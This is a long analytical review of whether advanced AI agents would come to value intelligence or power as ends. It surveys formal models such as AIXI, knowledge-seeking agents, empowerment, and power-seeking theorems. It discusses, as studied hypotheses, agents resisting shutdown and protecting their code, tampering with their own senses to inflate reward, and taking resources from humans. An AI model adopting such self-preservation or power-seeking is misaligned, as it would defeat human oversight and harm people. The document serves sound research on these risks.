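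Land makes the choice starker than it is. Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out which changes to his values he would accept. He can also rely on thought to make a decision without wanting thought above everything else. The titanium-cube maker would take a pill that made it cleverer, as long as it expected to keep wanting cubes.

Land also makes the more practical argument that a mind devoted to increasing its own intelligence would defeat one held back by other goals. If that is true, it doesn't matter whether the other mind has good philosophical reasons to refuse the pill.

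### Would competition favour intelligence for its own sake?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 LessWrong forum post, develops this argument. It grants that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, the kind of possibility Armstrong defends, but doubts that one would emerge from realistic training, self-improvement and competition. Bostrom had left some room for this view by allowing that minds that can modify themselves may face "dynamical constraints" on their goals.

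According to the post, a paperclip maximiser has several handicaps. It must keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changes, and keep treating paperclips as its final goal even after realising that it wants them only because of an accident of training. It must also resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. A rival that values intelligence directly doesn't have these handicaps, and its advantage grows over time.

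How far an agent with an odd goal falls behind depends on how much of its resources the goal uses up. Suppose two agents can each double their resources in every period, but one loses a fixed share of its holdings each time to the upkeep of its goal. The doubling can't last very long, because the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and an agent that began with a single atom would own all of them after about 266 doublings. By then, an agent that loses 1% each period has 7% as much as its rival, while one that loses a millionth has 99.97% as much.

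The disadvantage of remembering what a paperclip is seems much closer to a millionth than to 1%, because the agent doesn't need the concept while it is designing spacecraft. It can also wait until it has won before making any paperclips. The post accepts that the agent could pursue science and computing power "for now", but questions whether it would keep its motives after reflecting on them. This argument is separate from the one about competition, and weaker, since an agent that foresees losing its goal has reason to protect it. Some goals do stop making sense as an agent learns more, but the concept of a "paperclip" seems much more likely to survive a revolution in physics than that of a "soul".

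An agent that loves intelligence is also at a disadvantage, because it may work on beautiful problems while its rivals build defences. One commenter on the post doubts that intelligence would win at all. Ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and the commenter suggests that huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly and steal useful mechanisms from each other might outcompete very intelligent ones. The reply is that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but the commenter's artificial replicators would adapt much faster.

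The post also cites human history as evidence that goals broaden as minds grow more capable, since an instinct to explore the next valley eventually led us to map the cosmic microwave background. But the same history shows that what a creature was selected for is a poor guide to what it wants. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and some of those descendants use birth control or join monasteries. Competition could likewise select for intelligence and produce an agent that wants something else. The post does name evidence that would count against its view, such as highly capable models that keep their literal training goals through major changes in how they understand the world.

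### Wanting power for itself

An agent can seek power because it calculates that power is useful, without wanting it as an end, just as it can seek knowledge without curiosity. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged even without a survival instinct. Similarly, according to *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, a superintelligence would want to stop humans from building a rival because the rival might force it to divide up the universe's resources. *Paperclips can't fight back* notes that accumulating resources serves many goals, so hoarding them is poor evidence that an agent values them for their own sake. The cube-maker would also refuse to start wanting power as an end, because it might then keep titanium instead of making it into cubes.

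Training could still produce such a desire, under conditions much like those for curiosity. Gwern says that an agent won't come to care about self-preservation if an episode, a single run of its task, offers no long-term rewards, because it has nothing to survive for. The same should apply to power, which is worth acquiring only if there is time left to use it. An agent trained on long tasks, in which early gains in money or access bring rewards much later, might come to value those gains directly, as a miser does. Sharing reduces this pressure less than it reduces the pressure toward curiosity, because a thousand robots can use one robot's discovery, but each needs its own energy.

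The argument from selection is also stronger for power. Competition favours knowledge only when it helps an agent survive or spread, but control over resources is much of what agents compete for. *There is only one goal or drive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that an organism that doesn't put self-perpetuation above everything else will disappear before it can achieve any other goal. This is too strong, because Pacific salmon die after spawning once, and their species survives because they leave offspring, whatever they want. Selection explains why the surviving agents have the means to persist and spread, but it doesn't show whether they value those means as ends.

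Wanting power as an end would give an agent an advantage if agents with other goals stopped competing too soon. A paperclip maximiser has to decide when it is safe to convert its weapons factories to making paperclips. If it converts them too early, a rival that never stops arming will defeat it. An agent that wants only power can't make that mistake. But a superintelligence should be good at judging when it is safe, and the better its judgement, the smaller the power-seeker's advantage. If it never becomes safe, the paperclip maximiser will keep arming too, and neither agent's goal will give it an advantage.

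Agents that want power only as a means can cooperate more easily than agents that want it for its own sake. Two agents that both want as many paperclips as possible can merge, and either will hand over its factories if the other can run them better, but two agents that each want control for themselves can't both have it. An agent that wants power for itself may not be able to trust even its own copies, unless it counts their power as its own. If agents can inspect each other's goals, they have good reason to combine against one that wants control above everything else. An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake would be easier to cooperate with, because it can share a discovery without losing it, though it would still compete for energy and telescopes.

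One agent might also win before selection has time to shape any agent's goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* presents this as the strongest objection to its argument, and replies that the winner would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants. The winner would need intelligence and control for these tasks, but it wouldn't need to value either as an end.

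Competition could start again among the winner's scattered copies, but only if their goals came to differ. The winner could make accidental differences very rare. If each copy stored its goal in three places, and each record had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption, about three copies in a trillion would have two or more corrupt records. A majority vote would recover the original goal in all the others. This would not help if copies with intact records disagreed about what the goal meant.

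## Mathematical models of an agent that seeks knowledge

We can mathematically define an agent that wants knowledge for its own sake and work out what it would do, whether or not training would ever produce one. The usual starting point is AIXI, a reward-maximising agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It is an ideal that no real computer could run. AIXI repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each starts with a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so an environment that takes 11 bits to describe starts with half the weight of one that takes 10. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and follows the plan with the highest expected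 total reward, averaged over all the environments by weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments.

### Replacing reward with surprise

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) objects that AIXI needs a "teacher" to define its tasks through rewards, so it isn't fully autonomous. AIXI can also stop learning too early, because it tries something new only if it expects more reward from doing so. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that this is too little exploration to correct a biased prior. If AIXI starts out confident that a certain door leads to years without reward, it may never open the door and find out it was wrong.

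Orseau keeps AIXI's beliefs and its way of planning, but makes utility depend on what the agent learns. In the version that is easiest to compare with later work, the utility of an observation e is how much it surprises the agent:

u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e, given h and a).

Here h is the history of everything the agent has done and seen, a is the action it has just taken, and ξ(e, given h and a) is the probability it gave to seeing e next. It gets that probability by averaging the predictions of its hypotheses:

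ξ(e, given h and a) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e, given h and a), summed over every hypothesis ν,

where w(ν) is the agent's current probability that ν is the true environment, and ν(e, given h and a) is the probability of e if it is. The logarithm measures surprise in bits. An observation with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and one that was certain carries none.

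Surprise and knowledge coincide if the environment is deterministic. Suppose the agent has eight equally likely deterministic hypotheses, and only two predict what it sees. The observation had probability 2/8, so it carries 2 bits of surprise, and the agent has ruled out six hypotheses. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write the utility as u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments still consistent with the history. In this example ρ(h) falls from 1 to 1/4. Researchers call the agent with the logarithm "Shannon" and the one without it "Square", and both do best by ruling out as much prior weight as possible.

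### Replacing surprise with information

If the environment is noisy, an agent can be surprised without learning anything. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore define an agent, KL-KSA, that tries to gather as much information about the world as possible. Its utility is the information gain from each observation:

IG(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w′), where Ent(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν), summed over every hypothesis ν.

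The agent assigns the hypotheses probabilities w before it sees e and w′ afterwards. Ent(w) is the entropy of w, which measures how unsure the agent is about which hypothesis is true. The entropy is 3 bits when eight hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain.

Some algebra shows how the two utilities are related. Before the agent acts, it can expect

information gain = H(ξ) − Σ w(ν) × H(ν).

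H(ξ) is the surprise the agent expects from the action, and H(ν) is the surprise it would still expect if it knew that ν was true. So the information-seeker values an action at its expected surprise minus the part that is noise. If every hypothesis is deterministic, there is no noise to subtract, and the two agents agree on the value of every action. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives the expected gain in another form, as a weighted average of how far each hypothesis's predictions diverge from the agent's own. This is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the "KL" in the agent's name.

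Suppose the agent has two equally likely hypotheses, A and B, and can either flip or test. Flipping returns the result of a fair coin toss under both hypotheses. Testing returns 0 if A is true and 1 if B is true.

Each flip is worth 1 bit to the surprise-seeker, because each result has probability 1/2 and nothing the agent sees makes the next flip easier to predict. The test is worth 1 bit the first time and nothing after that, because the agent already knows the result.

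A flip is worth 0 to the information-seeker. The agent still assigns A and B a probability of 1/2 each afterwards, so the entropy of its beliefs stays at 1 bit. The test reduces that entropy to 0, a gain of 1 bit. After the test, the agent has nothing left to gain from any action.

With 100 actions to take, the surprise-seeker expects 100 bits from flipping the coin every time and also 100 bits from one test and 99 flips, so it has no reason to prefer learning the answer. If we replace the coin with a fair four-sided die, each roll gives 2 bits. Rolling every time then gives 200 bits, while one test and 99 rolls give 199, so the agent will roll the die until its time runs out and never find out which hypothesis is true.

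Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a similar result about a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent can either play with it, which keeps a display of random digits and colours running, or inspect it, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. The agent can observe the alarm in both cases. The Shannon and Square agents always skip the inspection, however little they discount the future, because the display keeps surprising them. An agent that maximises empowerment, a measure of control, also skips it, because its button presses affect the display.

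Viteri and colleagues count one policy as exploring strictly better than another if its results could stand in for whatever the other would observe, but not the reverse. They prove that total undiscounted information gain is always higher for the better policy if the agent has finitely many hypotheses and gives each some probability. This guarantee doesn't cover the alarm, which has infinitely many possible delays. Suppose the agent thinks that the alarm has a 1/2 chance of never ringing, a 1/4 chance of ringing at the first opportunity, a 1/8 chance of ringing at the second, and so on. The entropy of these beliefs is 2 bits, and in the long run the agent can expect to gain all 2 bits whether it inspects the machine or just listens. Maximizing the total therefore gives it no reason to inspect, even though an agent that only listens can never be sure that the alarm won't ring.

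### How much there is to learn

An information-seeker cannot expect to gain more than the entropy of its prior, the beliefs it started with. If the entropy of its beliefs is E₀ at the start and E₁, E₂, … Eₙ after each observation, its gains are E₀ − E₁, E₁ − E₂ and so on. When we add them up, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

total gain = E₀ − Eₙ ≤ E₀,

because entropy is never negative. A single observation can leave the agent less sure than before, but this doesn't affect the sum.

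*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses this bound to show that an agent explores less and less. The agent's probability of exploring is at most a fixed multiple of the information it expects to gain, so if the total is finite, the probability must shrink towards zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) relies on the same fact.

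An agent may never finish learning even when the total it can learn is limited. Suppose the test in our example is right only 90% of the time. The agent expects to gain 0.53 bits from the first test and 0.21 from the second, and the total approaches 1 bit without reaching it. This is an unbounded goal with bounded utility, like wanting digits of pi when having n digits gives a utility of n/(n + 1). An agent with no other goal would keep testing, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking that it has made 32.

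The prior can also have infinite entropy, even though its probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/2 to a group of 4 equally likely hypotheses, 1/4 to a group of 16 others, 1/8 to a group of 256 others, and so on, squaring the number of hypotheses each time. Identifying the true hypothesis takes 2 bits if it is in the first group, 4 if it is in the second and 8 if it is in the third. Each group therefore adds 1 bit to the expected total (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8), and since there are infinitely many groups, the total is infinite.

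AIXI's prior also has infinite entropy. For each k, some environments contain a random table of 2^k binary digits. Because k takes few bits to describe, the combined weight of these environments shrinks no faster than about 1/k². But finding out which table is the real one takes about 2^k bits, so they contribute at least about 2^k/k² to the entropy, which grows without limit as k increases.

However much an agent with this prior has learned, it still expects an infinite amount of information to remain, because infinitely many more complicated environments also fit everything it has seen. Its aim and its utility are both unbounded. Yet in any environment it considers possible, the amount it needs to learn is finite. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,024, ten doublings are enough to make it certain. An agent in a simple world could therefore have almost everything right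 and still expect its greatest discoveries to lie ahead. Whether the agent always expects infinitely more to learn depends on the prior its designers chose, and they could choose one with finite entropy.

If the total is infinite, the agent also can't rank two plans when it expects infinite information from both. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a finite horizon, so that only the information the agent receives up to a certain step counts, and Leike and Hutter give the agent a finite lifetime. Both make the expected total finite. Even with a finite total, the agent in our example needs a deadline or discounting to have a reason to take the test today rather than in a million years. Some utility functions even reward delay. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of an agent that receives 1 − 1/t if it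 first presses a button at time t. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so it has no best plan.

Discounting makes the agent act sooner but also more impatient. If each step of delay halves the value of a bit, 1 bit now is worth as much as 1,024 bits ten steps later, and the agent will neglect long studies in favour of quick, trivial ones.

### Convergence and traps

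Orseau's 2011 paper proves that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which set how much weight the agent gives each future step. This means the value of its actions approaches that of the best possible actions over time. Leike and Hutter report that the surprise-seeker and the information-seeker both have this property in every deterministic computable environment.

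KL-KSA can also learn in noisy environments. Orseau and colleagues show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, whereas AIXI in general learns only the value of the actions it takes. Their definition works for any countable set of hypotheses and any prior over them, but the set has to contain the true environment.

"Optimal" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. An agent that broke its only telescope on the first day would still count as optimal if it then did as well as possible without one.

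Knowledge-seekers can also serve as components of agents with other goals. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp follows KL-KSA's policy whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise maximises reward. Although the threshold falls towards zero, so do the share of time that BayesExp spends exploring and its average shortfall in reward compared with the best policy. While it explores, an observer could not distinguish it from an agent whose final goal is knowledge. Cohen and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee for a reward-seeker that looks only a limited distance ahead, showing that the shortfall itself disappears, not just its average.

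Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent stuck in a trap can learn nothing more, so it loses all the information it expected to gather elsewhere. Suppose an agent can learn 10 bits in the open and 3 more behind a door, but the door has a 10% chance of being a trap. If we ignore what the agent learns from discovering whether the door is a trap, it can expect to learn 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 bits by opening the door at once, or 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 12.7 bits by learning everything else first.

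An agent that doesn't discount the future will therefore leave the door until last, but it will still open it, even if the door is 99% likely to be a trap, because by then it will have nothing safer left to learn. An agent whose prior has infinite entropy may never run out of safer things to learn.

The agent can also avoid a trap only if it has some reason to expect it. Cohen and Hutter (2020) find in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under an assumption about the environment, asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. To guarantee nearly the best reward in every possible environment, an agent has to keep trying actions that look bad in case they turn out to be good, and some of those actions may be fatal. This is consistent with the result about KL-KSA, which maximises information and has no such guarantee about reward. Cohen and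 Hutter propose an agent that only aims to approach a mentor's performance.

### Agents that can deceive themselves

Ring and Orseau asked what an agent would do if it could tamper with its own senses. They imagined four agents modelled on AIXI, each with a "delusion box" that can replace incoming observations with whatever the agent programs it to show. They also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent could in effect die.

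| Agent | What it gets utility from | What it does with the box | What it does if it can lose its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum | Behaves like an agent that wants only to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Forges the observations | Depends on the goal, but may look for a safe place to use the box |
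| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Shows itself something predictable | Behaves much like the survival agent, but the box blinds it to threats |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses | Doesn't use it consistently | Protects its code and keeps investigating |

The reward-seeker doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it would get without the box, out of a maximum of 1. Using the box gives it at least P, while not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), so it will use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 if r is 0.5. The goal-seeker may use the box at a much lower P. Its utility halves with every step it takes to succeed, so if it can forge the right observations in 3 steps but needs 10 to reach the goal without the box, it will use the box if P exceeds 1/128.

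The difference between the prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker matters more here because both have epistemic goals. The prediction-seeker aims to predict correctly, which it can do every time by watching a blank screen. The knowledge-seeker aims to learn, so it gains nothing from a screen it programmed itself and can already predict. A designer who wanted an agent to investigate the world, but gave it only the goal of predicting correctly, would get an agent that avoids investigating.

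This result depends on the agent knowing what the box will do. If a surprise-seeker could connect the box to a truly random source, such as a radioactive sample, it might prefer watching the sample to watching the world, just as it preferred the four-sided die to the test. Ring and Orseau avoid this problem by treating every environment as a deterministic program, so each click of the detector counts as a discovery. In a world with real noise, only an information-seeker would be reliably uninterested in the sample.

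The reward-seeker can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code is intact, so it becomes a survival agent, concerned only with keeping its code. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case in which the only possible replacement for the agent is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. They also argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Once it thinks an action is likely enough to delete it, it never tries that action again, so it won't notice if the action later becomes harmless.

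The knowledge-seeker also tries to protect its code, because a less intelligent version of itself would choose poor experiments. As Omohundro would expect, it has reason to preserve itself even though it doesn't value survival as an end. It can't simply hide, because it gets no utility unless it keeps encountering things it can't yet predict. Ring and Orseau still expect the threat of death to make it more timid.

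They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for an artificial general intelligence. They offer mostly informal "arguments" instead of proofs, but these are a good reason to prefer this design if the main worry is self-deception. They are a much weaker reason to think the agent would be safe, because its utility function gives no weight to what happens to the things it studies.

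How an agent treats the risk of death can also depend on a technical detail. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing observations, so the probabilities they give to the next observation add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter say that researchers often interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, but that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance. Leike and Hutter give an example in which the missing probability causes trouble. One action has a 10% chance of revealing which of two hypotheses is true, and otherwise the environment ends. Another has a 50% chance of returning 0 under both hypotheses, which reveals nothing, and otherwise the environment ends. The surprise-seeker's formula values the informative action at 0.43 bits and the useless one at 0.5. If we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the values become 1 bit and 0, which seems right,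 but the agent then ignores the 90% chance that the informative action will end the environment.

### What the models leave out

The biggest omission is the limit on how much an agent can compute. Ring and Orseau run their agents' code on an infinitely fast device outside the environment, and the other models assume that the agent can work out everything its hypotheses imply. Leike and Hutter prove that a computer could approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker in a weak sense. It could keep revising its choice of action and would eventually settle on a good one, but it could never determine that it had done so. Planning takes a lot of computation even in tiny worlds. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4^100 possible histories of 100 steps, or about 10^60.

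These models place no limit on an agent's computation, so mathematics has no value to the agent. Working out the digits of pi does not rule out any hypothesis about the environment, because the digits follow from pi's definition. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would likewise have an information gain of zero, so these agents would have no reason to take over the Earth to build computers for a proof, as Minsky's machine does. A real agent that wanted knowledge would have to compute as well as observe, and would therefore have reasons, which these models do not capture, to acquire processors and energy.

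The entropy bound is also less reassuring for a real agent. An agent could remove all its uncertainty about the rules of chess in a few minutes, yet nobody knows whether White can force a win. If knowledge includes the consequences of what an agent already knows, the agent can have no information left to gain about the world and still have an endless amount to find out.

These models also assign equal value to every bit of information. Learning whether a coin under a cup shows heads is worth as much as learning whether there is life on Mars, if the agent initially gave each a probability of one half. That conflicts with Treanor's point that truths differ in size. A hypothesis here is a complete description of the environment, so the position of a grain of sand can count for as much as a law of physics. An information-seeking agent might still study the laws first, because one law settles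 many questions, but it could then spend a very long time on details such as the positions of grains of sand.

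## Mathematical models of an agent that seeks power

Empowerment is the best-known definition of power that doesn't mention an agent's other goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a utility function for any animal or robot. They noticed that chimpanzees strive for status, people for money, and good players of the board game Othello try to have many moves available. They suggested that all three are trying to reach situations in which they could do many different things.

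### Empowerment

The definition comes from the mathematics of communication. The capacity of a telephone line is the greatest amount of information that the signal coming out can carry about the signal going in, if the sender uses the line as well as possible. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent as if it were sending a message to itself through the world. The message is a sequence of n actions, and what arrives is the reading on the agent's sensors after the last action. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

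empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S, given A), over every way of choosing the actions.

A is the sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and H is entropy. The difference, called the mutual information between A and S, measures how much of the uncertainty about the reading comes from the agent's choice rather than chance. If a lever always moves a platform in the direction the agent chooses, left or right, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If the platform goes the wrong way 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits. An agent with a hundred levers that all produce the same reading has an empowerment of 0.

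A knowledge-seeker's expected information gain is also mutual information, but it links what the agent sees to its hypotheses instead of to its actions.

If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves this by having the agent pick one action sequence for each reachable state and choose among these sequences with equal probability, which makes the outcome as uncertain as possible beforehand.

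Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment for an agent that can move to any of the four adjacent squares on an open grid or stay where it is. Far from the walls, it can reach 5 squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only 3 squares and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. In two steps, it can reach 13 squares far from the walls (3.70 bits) and 6 from a corner (2.58 bits).

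Now suppose the agent is in the corner with a complete and correct map. A knowledge-seeker has no reason to move, because it can already predict what it would see after any move. An empowerment-seeker still prefers the centre, because knowing the map doesn't change how many squares it can reach from the corner. If it looks only one step ahead, all squares away from the walls are equally good, but if it looks further ahead, it prefers squares closer to the centre.

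### Control that the agent can see

Empowerment counts only the effects an agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push equally well whether or not it could sense the box. Over five steps, an agent that senses only its own position has 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere, equivalent to 61 distinguishable outcomes. An agent that also senses the box has up to 7.79 bits near the box, or about 221 outcomes.

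An empowerment-seeker therefore has reason to improve its sensors, which could make it look like a knowledge-seeker. But it wants only sensors that show the effects of its own actions. Klyubin and colleagues' companion paper, *Empowerment*, gives the example of an animal that lives in total darkness. Its eyes add to its empowerment only if it can also produce a flash that they can see. In that case, empowerment favours keeping both, even if they have no other use. By the same reasoning, a telescope trained on distant galaxies is useless to an empowerment-seeker until the agent can affect those galaxies or use what it learns to gain control elsewhere.

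The definition also has a loophole. An agent that can set every pixel on a screen of a million black or white pixels has a million bits of empowerment in a single step, so it might prefer looking at its screen to governing a planet. Viteri and colleagues' empowerment-seeker did something similar when it played with a display and skipped the inspection. A designer could close the loophole by specifying which parts of the world count, but empowerment would then no longer measure power in general.

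Empowerment can also be a bounded goal. In a later survey, also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) consider an agent that looks 100 steps ahead in a maze of 100 squares. It can reach every square from any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and it has no reason to prefer one square to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". A superintelligence that could get anywhere from anywhere might likewise stop caring where it was. It would still avoid destruction, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

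### Control as an end and as a means

To calculate empowerment, we imagine the agent varying its actions as informatively as possible, though it doesn't actually behave that way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats the imagined behaviour as a device for scoring a state. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains that a simple empowerment-seeker calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next, then moves to the one with the highest empowerment.

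An agent that wants empowerment as an end therefore uses its options only to keep them or to get more. It won't walk to a reward in the corner of the grid and stay there, as an agent that wants the reward would, because its one-step empowerment would fall from 2.32 bits to 1.58. Salge and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that an empowerment-maximiser will not seek out a goal state that isn't highly empowered.

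Salge and colleagues also ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open. The researchers think evolution may have given animals a general preference for being prepared, because working out how each choice affects survival is too hard, though they say the evidence is not yet conclusive. If they are right, this preference is another case of a useful means becoming an end.

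Whether agents that each maximise their own empowerment can coexist depends on their environment. Salge and colleagues describe simulations in which one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense, and others in which they all end up with a lot of it.

### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Other mathematical models treat power as a means and describe when an agent with some other final goal would seek it. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to prove a version of Omohundro's argument. They divide the universe into a finite number of regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources in a region determine what it can do there. A resource can be anything that makes further actions possible, including a technology. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities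 it assigns to the final states of the regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main concept is a "cheap lunch", a course of action in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually generate more energy than went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch available there fits with its plans elsewhere, then at least one of its best strategies extracts resources from the region. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all its best strategies do so. If the agent cares a little about the region, so that changes there can affect its utility by at most c, it will still extract resources whenever doing so gains it more than c elsewhere.

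They illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, which the agent can use to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent wants 1s, but values them more in some regions than in others. Suppose its home region contains three 0s, and a 1 there is worth 1 to it, while a neighbouring region contains three 1s, each worth w.

| What the agent burns | Final utility |
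|---|---|
| One 0 at home | 1 + 3w |
| One 0 at home and one of the neighbours' bits | 2 + 2w |
| All three of the neighbours' bits | 3 |

The agent burns everything the neighbours have if w is below 1/2, takes one bit if w is between 1/2 and 1, and leaves them alone if w is above 1.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results unsurprising because we already knew that agents that care nothing for humanity won't treat it well. He compares such agents to himself grinding coffee beans every morning without worrying about the beans' welfare. He adds that designers choose w and could make it large.

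But a large w protects the neighbours only if the agent wants their region to be the way they want it. If they prefer 0s, an agent that strongly prefers 1s there will turn as many of their bits into 1s as it can. Designers would have to give the agent the right preferences about the region as well as strong ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely to happen by default, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad is right that their theorems don't establish this. He also suggests other remedies that the theorems don't cover, such as limiting how much utility the agent can gain, making it averse to risk, or telling it to ignore acts that humans would probably judge catastrophic.

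### Counting the goals that favour power

Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't say how many goals would make power worth seeking. Alexander Turner and colleagues took up that question in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In Thorstad's simplified version of their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward R(s) in each state s. It multiplies future rewards by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, and it always follows the best policy for its rewards. We may not know what those rewards are, but we can average over the possibilities. The power of a state is then

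Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can get by starting at s and acting optimally. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being there. The fraction in front converts the total back to the scale of a single step's reward.

Suppose an agent must enter one of k rooms and stay there for ever, and each room's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The agent picks the best room, whose reward averages k/(k + 1). Its power is therefore 1/2 with one room, 2/3 with two and 5/6 with five. Its empowerment in the same three cases is 0, 1 and 2.32 bits. Both increase with the number of rooms, but Turner's measures how well an agent with an unknown goal could expect to do.

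In their main theorem, Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures available from one state include all those available from another, after we relabel some states, then the state with more futures is at least as powerful for most goals. Here "most" means that, for any beliefs about the rewards, if we reassign the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many reassignments favour the state with more futures as favour the other. They prove a similar result for actions that each lead to a part of the world the agent can't otherwise reach.

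For example, suppose an agent can shut down forever or settle in one of two rooms, and the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

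Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, regardless of how its rewards might have been reassigned. A claim about "most" reassignments can therefore only describe other agents that designers might have built, and designers don't choose goals at random. For example, a person might be able to help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most reassignments of moral value among these acts would favour one of the three harmful ones, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her.

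Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggested in 2022 that training with different reward settings would give advanced agents different internal goals, most of which would favour power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they have proved. The more accurately developers can choose an agent's goals, the more his objection matters. If they have little control over what training produces, the proportion of possible goals that favour power is more informative, although some unintended goals will still be more likely than others.

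Thorstad's best objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the rest of the world has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 98% of the reassignments. So the argument that agents will resist shutdown also implies that they will lock themselves away to count sheep. We could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, but that reply depends on what the agent cares about and not just on the number of states.

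Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, as Thorstad reports it, limits the conclusion further. Gallow finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, we can expect it to favour only a few things, such as preserving its options, keeping its present goals and leaving less to chance. He doubts that these preferences give the agent a reason to disempower humanity, since doing so would leave it with fewer agents to interact with and might reduce its options. That seems right for an agent that depends on people, but a superintelligence that could do anything people can do would lose much less.

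### Whose ignorance the measure reflects

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "power". An agent may control resources that matter to humanity, be well placed to reach its own goal whatever happens, or be well placed to reach many of the goals that an observer thinks it might have. Turner's measure is of the third kind, so it depends partly on the observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. An agent that knows its own goal has reason to prepare for surprises, but may have no reason to prepare for goals it doesn't have.

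Levinstein and Rushing give the example of a great mathematician who wants to spend her life proving theorems. She needs to stay alive and have some money, and she would cross the street for an extra $10 million. But she might not spend much of her life trying to get rich. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

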